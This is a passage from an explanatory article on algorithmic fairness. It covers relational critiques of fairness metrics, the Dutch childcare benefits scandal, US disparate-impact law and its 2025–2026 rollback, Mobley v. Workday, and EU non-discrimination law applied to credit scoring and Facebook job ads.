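The account also requires designers to make a system's reasons intelligible to patients, though they need not publish the whole system. It requires policymakers to help patients contest decisions, and to prohibit a healthcare algorithm if nobody can answer a patient's request for justification. That prohibition might deprive patients of an accurate diagnostic tool whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

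### Questions to ask before choosing a metric

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) applies relational ideas to the conflict between fairness metrics. He imagines a tool that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend, which would satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. He argues that past and present discrimination has exposed Black Americans to conditions that lead to crime. Courts that relied on the perfect tool would therefore still jail a larger share of Black defendants, in effect punishing them for those conditions.

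Before choosing a metric, Green would ask whether the difference between the groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the usual metrics. Otherwise, he looks for reforms to what happens before and after the decision. Better access to education and housing could reduce the difference in risk. Courts could also make a high risk score less harmful by offering support instead of detention. Several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending.

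Green waits until then to ask whether an algorithm would help. It may be a different kind of algorithm from the one first proposed, such as software that speeds up the deletion of old criminal records.

In the lender's case, Green would ask why only 320 in 1,000 members of group B would repay, and what happens to people who are refused. Steadier work might raise that number. If landlords let tenants pay deposits in instalments, fewer people would need a loan to rent a flat. Such reforms would make the choice between metrics matter less, but most are outside the lender's control, and it must still choose until they happen.

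Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who builds on Young, argues that fairness metrics grew out of theories of distributive justice and leave out structural injustice. She would first ask which social processes produced the gap between groups A and B, and who is responsible for changing them. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane would start with the people a system is most likely to harm. Asking them first allows for the answer that nobody should build the system. Birhane also warns that correcting a dataset does not remove the injustices that shaped it. Naudts (2024) draws on Young's model of democracy to propose institutions that would let people express their needs and be heard.

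### Representational harm

A system causes representational harm by how it portrays people, such as by stereotyping, demeaning, misnaming or ignoring them. Researchers contrast this with allocative harm, in which people are denied a loan, a job or some other good. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. The label repeated an old racist insult, though it didn't deny them a loan or job.

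Airport body scanners that recognise only two sexes can flag transgender travellers for a search. These travellers may catch the same flights as everyone else, but only after staff have treated their bodies as a problem.

A system can cause both kinds of harm at once, for instance when a government agency treats a parent as a likely fraudster and stops her benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

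The Dutch tax administration pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud became public, politicians demanded tougher checks. The administration began using a risk classification model that gave applications a score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International, these officials could not see why an application had scored so highly.

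Until 2018, one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A low income could also raise the score. Investigators also used nationality outside the model when they looked for organised fraud. In one case, suspicions about some Ghanaian applicants led officials to request a list of all applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Parents under investigation could lose their payments before anyone had proved fraud. If officials found a mistake, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded repayment of the whole year's benefit. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, and refused them payment plans. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no clear answer, and some received their files with many pages blacked out. The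 scandal harmed tens of thousands of families. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and some couples separated.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the administration's harsh treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration's use of nationality in the model and in fraud investigations was unlawful and discriminatory. The administration had also kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier.

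That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report "Unprecedented Injustice" that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and officials, but also the parliament that had passed such a rigid law and the administrative courts that had upheld its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021, and in 2022 ministers acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration.

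An auditor who compared rates by nationality could have found some of these wrongs but not others.

| What happened | Would a parity metric reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The model sent non-Dutch applicants for checks more often | Yes, by comparing selection rates |
| Honest non-Dutch applicants faced more checks than honest Dutch ones | Yes, by comparing false positive rates, if the records of who was honest are reliable |
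| Officials treated nationality as a sign of risk | Only if it changed the rates |
| Officials could not see the reasons for a score | No |
| Small mistakes led to repayment of a full year's benefit | No, if the rule applied to everyone |
| Parents could not learn what they had done wrong | No, if this happened equally often in each group |

Comparing selection rates could have exposed the use of nationality years earlier. False positive rates would have been harder to trust, because they depended on investigators who treated minor errors as fraud.

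The administration could also have equalised the rates by levelling down. Suppose the model selects 100 of 10,000 honest Dutch applicants (1%) and 50 of 1,000 honest non-Dutch applicants (5%). If the administration selected 5% of the Dutch group too, another 400 honest families would face the same accusations and demands.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. It selected applications for checking, but people wrote the repayment rules and decided whether to believe the parents. Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a listener give someone less credibility than she deserves. Officials who assumed that foreign parents were lying committed this injustice, whatever the model's error rates.

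### Measuring standing

The table also shows that the wrongs a parity metric misses are hard to count, which is a difficulty for the relational reading. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) criticizes relational egalitarians for having no theory of fairness as rigorous as their rivals'. Without a precise standard, nobody could disprove a company's claim that it respects its customers.

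Some signs of disrespect are easy to count. An auditor could have recorded how many Dutch parents received a specific reason, how long they waited for a reply, and how often officials reversed decisions. These figures would have been strong evidence of disrespect, though they don't define respect.

Researchers have also tried to measure the social conditions behind a decision. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that auditors should look at social determinants (features of people's surroundings that shape their lives) as well as traits such as race and sex. It also shows theoretically that corrections based only on such traits can add to structural injustice. For instance, if the lender lowered its cut-off for everyone in group B, it might lend more to its members from prosperous districts while still refusing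 people in group A from poor ones.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test of how a model reaches its results. The auditor first calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each person's score, then uses a second model to predict people's group from these contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the test counts the groups as treated differently, even if they have the same approval rates. For example, postcodes could lower group B's scores by ten points on average while employment history raises them by ten.

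The lender would fail this test because the contributions add up to the score, which is a proxy for ethnicity. Yet the lender applied one rule to everyone, so failing the test does not prove that it treated anyone as inferior. The test would also miss disrespect that affects both groups equally.

Ferrara also studies social networks and rankings, where an algorithm can make already marginalized people less visible. He uses "structural" more broadly than Young does, for any setting in which relationships shape outcomes. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) examines how to measure wrongs like those Fricker described, which harm people in their role as sources of knowledge.

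### Who gets the loan, and what explains standing

Even a perfect measure of respect would not determine whom the lender should choose. If the lender could not afford to lend to everyone in the high band, it could draw lots, serve the first to apply or favour those in greatest need, all while treating everyone respectfully. Anderson can reply that her theory is not meant to settle every distribution, only to guarantee access to what people need to live as equals and to rule out humiliating ways of choosing. The lender needs some other principle for the remaining choices.

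Some egalitarians doubt that standing is separate from distribution. People often dominate others because they own housing or control credit, so sharing wealth more equally might end the domination. Respect could also be a good to distribute. Rawls, for example, included the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes.

*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022), which applies relational equality to hiring algorithms, accepts that equal relations depend partly on material equality, but adds that material equality also depends on equal relations. Young objected to treating rights and power as possessions, because both consist of rules and relationships that govern what people can do to one another. The Dutch case supports the view that standing is more than a share of goods. The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000, which could pay off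 debts, but it also had to withdraw the accusation of fraud.

The relational reading is hardest to apply to inequalities between people who have nothing to do with one another. Suppose two islands have no contact, and one has rich soil while the other is barren. Nobody dominates or insults anyone, so a relational egalitarian has no obvious reason to call the inequality unfair. A luck egalitarian does, because nobody chose where to be born. Groups A and B, by contrast, apply to the same lender and may compete for the same flats and jobs, so unequal access to credit can give one group power over the other.

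## Fairness as non-discrimination in United States law

Unequal power over housing and jobs is not in itself illegal in the United States. To challenge the refusal of a home or job in court, a person must identify a statute that covers the decision, a characteristic the statute protects and a wrong it forbids. The two main wrongs are disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification.

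### Intent and effect

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A manager who rejects a woman because he thinks customers prefer men commits disparate treatment. Her sex must be a reason for his decision, but he need not dislike women.

A lender can still discriminate intentionally when it uses a substitute for the forbidden trait. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch, accepts this even though it now wants to restrict discrimination claims. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), it says that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral feature because it expects that feature to track a protected one. A lender that scored postcodes to avoid group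 B would be liable, but one that scored them only because they predicted repayment would not, at least under this doctrine.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact as a form of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as covering practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

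Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court declined to apply the same rule under the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had challenged a test that they failed more often than white applicants. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids purposeful discrimination by government, and that an unequal effect alone does not violate it. A city's hiring test can therefore be constitutional and still breach Title VII.

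In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate impact harder to prove. An Alaskan salmon cannery employed mostly non-white workers on the canning lines and mostly white workers elsewhere. The Court held that this contrast was not enough and that the workers had to identify the hiring practice that caused it. It also required them to prove that the practice was unjustified. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. The Act kept the first requirement but reversed the second, so that the employer had to prove the practice was justified.

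### The three-step burden of proof

A disparate-impact case under Title VII now has three steps. Title VII doesn't cover loans, but the running example shows how the steps work.

First, the people complaining must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Members of group B could point to the lender's cut-off, or to one component of the score, such as points for unbroken employment.

The burden then shifts to the employer, who must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A lender would similarly have to show that its score predicts repayment. The lender's score does predict repayment, and it is calibrated in both groups.

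Finally, the plaintiffs can still win if they show that an equally effective alternative would reduce the disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Suppose the lender could count contributions to savings clubs at no extra cost. It would then make 500 loans to group A and 300 to group B, with the same 160 defaults as before. If it refused, it would lose, even though the alternative's approval rates of 50% and 30% are also far apart. If nobody could find such an alternative, the lender would win despite approval rates of 60% and 20%.

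### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines' four-fifths rule sets an 80% threshold for adverse impact.

The lender's approval rates of 20% and 60% give a ratio of one third, far below that threshold. To comply without changing group A's approvals, the lender would have to approve 48% of group B, which means 280 more loans. If all of these went to the low band, about 224 would default. The lender could also comply by cutting group A's loans from 600 to 250, which would be levelling down.

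Failing the test leads to further inquiry, including whether chance could explain the disparity. If a firm hires three of ten white applicants and two of ten Black applicants, the ratio is 67%, but hiring one more Black applicant would close the gap. Courts often ask whether a disparity is more than two or three standard deviations from what chance would produce. The lender's gap is about 18 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The lender may still have a good justification, which the ratio does not measure.

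An acceptable ratio at the end of the selection process does not rule out liability for an earlier step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion in a state agency, a ratio of 68%. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these final figures did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals the test excluded.

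The rule's result also depends on whether an auditor compares approval rates or refusal rates. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 79% of another, the second group's approval rate is 81% of the first's, and the lender passes. But the lender refuses 2% of the first group and 21% of the second, so members of the second group are about ten times as likely to be refused.

### How the doctrines differ from the metrics

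Disparate treatment has no close counterpart among the parity metrics, which compare groups. In a disparate treatment case, a court asks whether the individual applicant would have got the loan if her ethnicity had been different. If a loan officer refused one reliable member of group B out of prejudice and approved an unreliable one by mistake, the group's approval rate would still be 20%.

The first step of a disparate-impact case resembles demographic parity, with the four-fifths rule as a tolerance. The second step is closer to calibration or predictive parity, because the lender defends its score by showing that the score predicts repayment. Neither doctrine requires equalised odds. The 160 would-be repayers whom the lender refuses in group B might help to persuade a judge that a better score is possible, but the lender has no separate duty to give them the same chance of approval as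 would-be repayers in group A.

A parity formula also leaves out causation. Suppose a charity had encouraged everyone in group B to apply, including people with no income, while only confident people from group A applied. The lender could then argue that the mix of applicants caused the gap, but the formula would still give one third.

The statistics also leave out justification. A lender that sorted people by surname would have no defence, but it could produce the same 60% and 20% as one that sorted them by a sound prediction of repayment. The third step requires a comparison with scores that the lender never used, so an auditor would have to build and test other models. Equal statistics can therefore be evidence in a discrimination case, but building one of them into a model cannot guarantee compliance.

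### The government's case against disparate impact

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The administration mainly argues that the doctrine pushes employers into the discrimination that Title VII forbids. Its chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 54%. The city feared that Black candidates would sue if it used the results, so it discarded the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment, because it had rejected the results on account of race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case if it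 used them. A pass-rate ratio well below four-fifths was not sufficient evidence by itself.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) builds its argument on that predicament. It reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to watch its racial totals and adjust its practices until they balance. Because the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not pressure private firms to do so. Justice Antonin Scalia had made the same argument in a separate opinion in *Ricci*, and predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

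The office concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact is used to detect hidden intent to discriminate. It therefore proposes three limits. An employer need show only that its practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Complainants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. Any alternative they propose must work as well as the original practice, taking cost into account.

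The first limit would change the most. Suppose 52% of borrowers in a lender's high score band repaid, compared with 48% in its low band. The score would help slightly in predicting repayment. That might be enough for the office, but a judge who read "necessity" more literally would probably want better evidence. The office would also presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job, although they are very close to the two requirements over which Duke Power lost in *Griggs*.

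*Griggs* is also a problem for the Office of Legal Counsel's reading because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the finding was doubtful. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. These facts make hidden intent likely, but the Court did not give that as its reason for the decision, and the 1991 Act doesn't require proof of intent in a disparate-impact case.

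*Ricci* only partly supports the government. The city in that case discriminated because it feared liability, but the office acknowledges that the Court thought the city had too little basis for that fear. An employer that understood *Ricci* would know that it may keep a well-designed test despite a large gap in results. The Court also expressly left open whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional.

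The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued by the consumer-protection agency (FTC) in August 2026, adds practical objections. It repeats a wager by the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification, decisive in a real case, that has no disparate impact on any group. She has not had to pay. Her unclaimed offer is a good reason not to base liability on a disparity alone, but the second and third steps already prevent that. The FTC answers that the business-necessity defence gives little protection in practice, because cautious employers behave as if they didn't have it.

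The FTC also distrusts the statistics. Outside home lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can create or hide a disparity. The running example avoids this problem only by assuming that everyone's group is known.

### What federal agencies withdrew

The executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and they have since gone further. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding, arguing that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination. This withdrawal matters more than most because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties cannot sue to enforce such regulations,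 which leaves enforcement to the government.

The Justice Department's second opinion of June 2026 concerns the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which would govern the lender's ordinary loans. The Act forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and regulators had read it since 1977 as covering disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that "on the basis of" refers to a creditor's reasons. The Act has no phrase about results like those the Supreme Court has relied on when finding disparate-impact liability in other statutes, such as Title VII's ban on actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker.

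That argument has two difficulties. First, when Congress added race to the credit law in 1976, committees told courts in their reports to consider the effects of a creditor's practices and mentioned *Griggs* as a guide. The office answers that committee reports are not law and that these were written two years after Congress enacted the key words. Second, in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no phrase about results. The office thinks the Court borrowed the meaning from a neighbouring section that has one. In 2018 the same office had advised informally that the credit law could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact, but it then had to decide only whether that reading was permissible, not whether it was the best one.

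The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also enforces the credit law, adopted the narrower reading in an April 2026 rule. The FTC followed in August with a statement promising to bring no more disparate-impact claims of any kind. It has also proposed a separate statement on the accuracy of AI systems.

Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that on 29 June the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidance on voluntary affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on it in good faith. In October the commission withdrew its 2012 guidance on how employers should use arrest and conviction records, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of it.

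The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are next in line to be rescinded. The Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful, partly because of their demands on employers, which include 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common kind of study showing that a test predicts job performance. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue its rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, and said this would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

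On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual reports on the race and sex of workers, which firms with at least 100 employees had filed since 1966. Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026) quotes both sides. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, said it would look for "actual discrimination" instead of making employers sort their staff into categories. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting rules, and many firms told the commission through their trade groups that they would keep collecting the data to help them comply with the law.

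### The states' reply and the law that still binds

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which defends disparate-impact liability as a long-standing and constitutional way to remove barriers that exclude people without good reason. They agree with the Justice Department that this liability can expose well-hidden discriminatory intent. Unlike the Department, they think the law should also remove unintended barriers when a less harmful option is available. On their account, an employer has to justify its practice but does not have to match the racial make-up of its applicants.

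Neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges, and the FTC acknowledges that its statement is not binding and does not override state law. The statute therefore determines the position in federal law.

| Law | What it covers | Does disparate impact count? | Can private people sue over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
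| Equal protection | Acts of government | No, under *Washington v. Davis* | No |
| Title VII | Employment | Yes, under *Griggs* and the 1991 Act | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 and over | Yes, under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) | Yes, though courts disagree about job applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | Yes |
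| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit of all kinds | Unsettled | They can try |
| Title VI | Programmes with federal funding | Not under the Justice Department's current rules | No, under *Sandoval* |

The entry for credit is the least certain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether a borrower must prove intent. The federal appeals court for the western states said in 1982 that a borrower need not, and some trial judges there treat the question as settled, but that case concerned the breach of a specific regulation. If the lender sold mortgages, group B could also rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. The same score and counts could therefore lead to different results for a mortgage and a van loan.

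Even where individuals can sue, they now have less help from agencies. An agency can investigate a whole industry and demand records, while a rejected applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. Without the Uniform Guidelines, courts could still consider the four-fifths ratio, but employers and applicants would lose a shared starting point.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case applying these doctrines to hiring software is a private suit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at firms that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software. All of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

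Workday replied that it made no hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She reasoned that a vendor may be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it the task of rejecting candidates. If only employers could be liable, applicants would have to sue each firm separately, even though the same vendor's model may have rejected them at every one.

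In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. This was a preliminary ruling, and she did not decide whether the software had discriminated. Mobley would still have to identify a practice that caused older applicants to fare worse. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. The June opinion on Title VII from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does not block the age claim, because it expressly leaves age discrimination aside.

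### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado tried to prevent such disputes by regulating AI systems in advance. Its law SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of AI in important decisions, including lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The lender would have had to look for a gap like the one between groups A and B and manage the risk that it was unlawful.

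The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and, with SB 26-189 in 2026, replaced that duty with requirements for notice, explanation and human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the AI law now protects something closer to fair procedure. The lender would have to tell applicants about its system, explain its refusals and let people request human review. This could help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but it would do little for someone in group B whose file is accurate, because a reviewer who applies the same cut-off to the same facts will refuse her again.

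## Fairness in European law

Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with duties about notice, explanation and review. A lender in the European Union has both kinds of duty, because equality law, data protection law and the AI Act can all apply to the same credit score. Each law requires something that people call fairness, and a lender can comply with one while breaching another.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

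The EU's equality directives are laws that each member state must write into its own legal system. At work, they forbid discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only race or ethnic origin and sex. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) note that the directives do not cover a system that disadvantages people because of their income.

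Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Lawyers call the other person the comparator, and a claimant who cannot find a real one may use a hypothetical one. Suppose the lender added ethnicity to its score because this made the predictions more accurate. A member of group B would then score lower than a member of group A with the same income and history. This would be direct discrimination even if the lender bore no ill will, and the extra accuracy would be no defence.

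The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similarly strict view of insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). A directive barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, but let member states exempt them where accurate statistics showed that men and women posed different risks. After a Belgian consumer association challenged the exemption, the Court struck it down with effect from December 2012, because an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim. An insurer may no longer charge women less for car insurance because women as a group have fewer accidents, so a price can be unlawful even if it is perfectly calibrated. Insurers may still charge by age, because EU equality directives don't cover age outside employment.

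Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the person who applies the rule cannot justify it. For example, a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits excludes far more women than men.

The line between direct and indirect discrimination is not always clear. The Court treats a rule about pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish firm that financed car purchases asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and its close partner countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, reasoning that a person's country of birth does not by itself reveal their ethnicity. By the same logic, a lender's use of postcodes would probably not count as direct discrimination either.

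### The proportionality test

*CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about head height in other districts. The company said that people in the Roma district tampered with meters. A shopkeeper there, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read hers. The Court held that she could bring a claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect, but said that stereotypes about Roma could point to direct discrimination.

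If the discrimination was indirect, the company could try to justify it by showing that placing the meters high up served a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, and that no less harmful measure would work as well. Even then, the Court said, the practice could be disproportionate because it stigmatised a whole district and stopped customers from checking their own consumption.

That final step goes further than the American test, in which a justified practice is lawful if nobody can find an equally effective alternative. Even if the lender had no better way to predict defaults, a European court could ask whether the harm to group B was too great for what the lender gained.

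### No fixed threshold

European law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) collects the phrases the European Court of Justice has used for an unlawful gap, including "far more" and "considerably more". When the Court uses numbers, they vary. In several cases about part-time workers, it found a presumption of discrimination where 80% to 90% of the people affected were women. In another case, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, suggested that 60% would probably not be enough.

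In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for unfair dismissal in Britain. The Court thought this gap too small, on its face, to indicate sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap might be enough if it had persisted for a long time.

A claimant does not always need statistics. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a German state gave preference in legal training to applicants who had done military service. Since Germany conscripted only men, the Court considered the disadvantage to women obvious. Once a claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the other side.

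### What software can and cannot measure

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that nobody can automate this test, because judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. The Court once rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. Wachter and colleagues think judges and regulators, unlike software developers, have the democratic legitimacy to make such choices.

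Wachter and colleagues also see a danger in this flexibility. Without a standard measure, a company can choose whichever one makes its system look best. People may not know that an algorithm discriminates against them, because they never see how it treats others. Wachter and colleagues therefore want developers to produce standard evidence automatically and leave the verdict to judges.

Some of the Court's comparisons would make poor standards. In many cases it looked mainly at whether the protected group made up most of the people harmed, a method that protects small minorities least. Group B makes up two thirds of the lender's 1,200 refusals, well short of 80%. If only 100 members of group B had applied, with the same 20% approval rate, they would make up 80 of 480 refusals, or 17%.

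Wachter and colleagues prefer conditional demographic disparity, a measure that Kamiran and colleagues had proposed earlier under another name. An auditor first chooses a set of attributes, R, that might explain the gap. Among applicants who share R, the auditor then calculates

Approved(R) = group B's share of successful applicants, and

Refused(R) = group B's share of unsuccessful applicants.

There is a disparity if Refused(R) is larger than Approved(R). Suppose group A has 800 applicants with higher incomes and 200 with lower incomes, while group B has 200 and 800. The lender's decisions could then look like this:

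| | Approved: A | Approved: B | Refused: A | Refused: B | B's share of approved | B's share of refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 560 | 120 | 240 | 80 | 17.6% | 25.0% |
| Lower income | 40 | 80 | 160 | 720 | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Everyone | 600 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 25.0% | 66.7% |

Without conditioning on income, the two shares differ by 41.7 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each income class, the average shares after conditioning are 42.2% and 53.4%, a difference of 11.2 points. Income differences account for most of the gap, but a judge would want to know what explains the rest.

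Wachter and colleagues tried the measure on graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. In the six departments they examined, women made up 32% of the applicants admitted and 46% of those rejected. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. After conditioning on department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

The result depends heavily on the choice of R. If past discrimination lowered group B's incomes, conditioning on income conceals some of the injustice. Conditioning on the lender's own bands would leave nothing to compare, because everyone in the high band gets a loan and nobody in the low band does. Any lender could then clear itself by treating its own rule as the explanation. Wachter and colleagues accept that a court must judge which explanations are legitimate, so their statistic can help structure the dispute but can't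 resolve it.

Weerts and colleagues warn engineers against treating the law as a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to an answer. They cite an Austrian measure that reduced very large pensions and mostly affected older men. An Advocate General reasoned that these men had large pensions partly because men had long earned more than women, and that the measure needed less justification because it did not deepen that inequality. A similar gap that harmed women might have needed more. An auditor who sees only the rates at which men and women are affected cannot tell these cases apart.

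Weerts and colleagues want developers to ask why a particular division of benefits is right and who should bear the cost of inequality. This is good advice, but a developer who follows it still won't know what a court will accept. Some lawyers expect courts to accept accuracy as justification for most algorithms. Weerts and colleagues reply that a system can score well on a test because the test data contain the same bias as the training data.

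The law is clearer on levelling down. Austria once gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. In *Cresco* (2019), the Court held that until the law changed, employers had to offer the same benefit to other workers and could not take it away from those who had it. Austria then abolished the holiday. A legislature may therefore level down, even if an employer may not do so before the law changes.

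### Job adverts on Facebook

Two equality bodies applied the law on indirect discrimination to Meta's advertising system in 2025. Global Witness, a campaign group, had placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex and checked who saw them. In a similar British test in 2021, the group reported that 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women.

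In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads on Facebook. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports the finding that the system mainly showed ads for "typically female professions" to women. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute accepted Global Witness's research as enough to presume discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut that presumption. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to counteract it.

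In October the Défenseur des Droits, France's rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Global Witness brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory, but NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that Meta rejected the ruling. Neither body's findings bind Meta as a court judgment would.

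The central issue in these cases was who saw the adverts, a comparison close to demographic parity. Accurate predictions would not resolve the complaint, because even if women click on adverts for mechanics' jobs less often on average, a woman who wants such a job loses her chance when Facebook doesn't show it to her.

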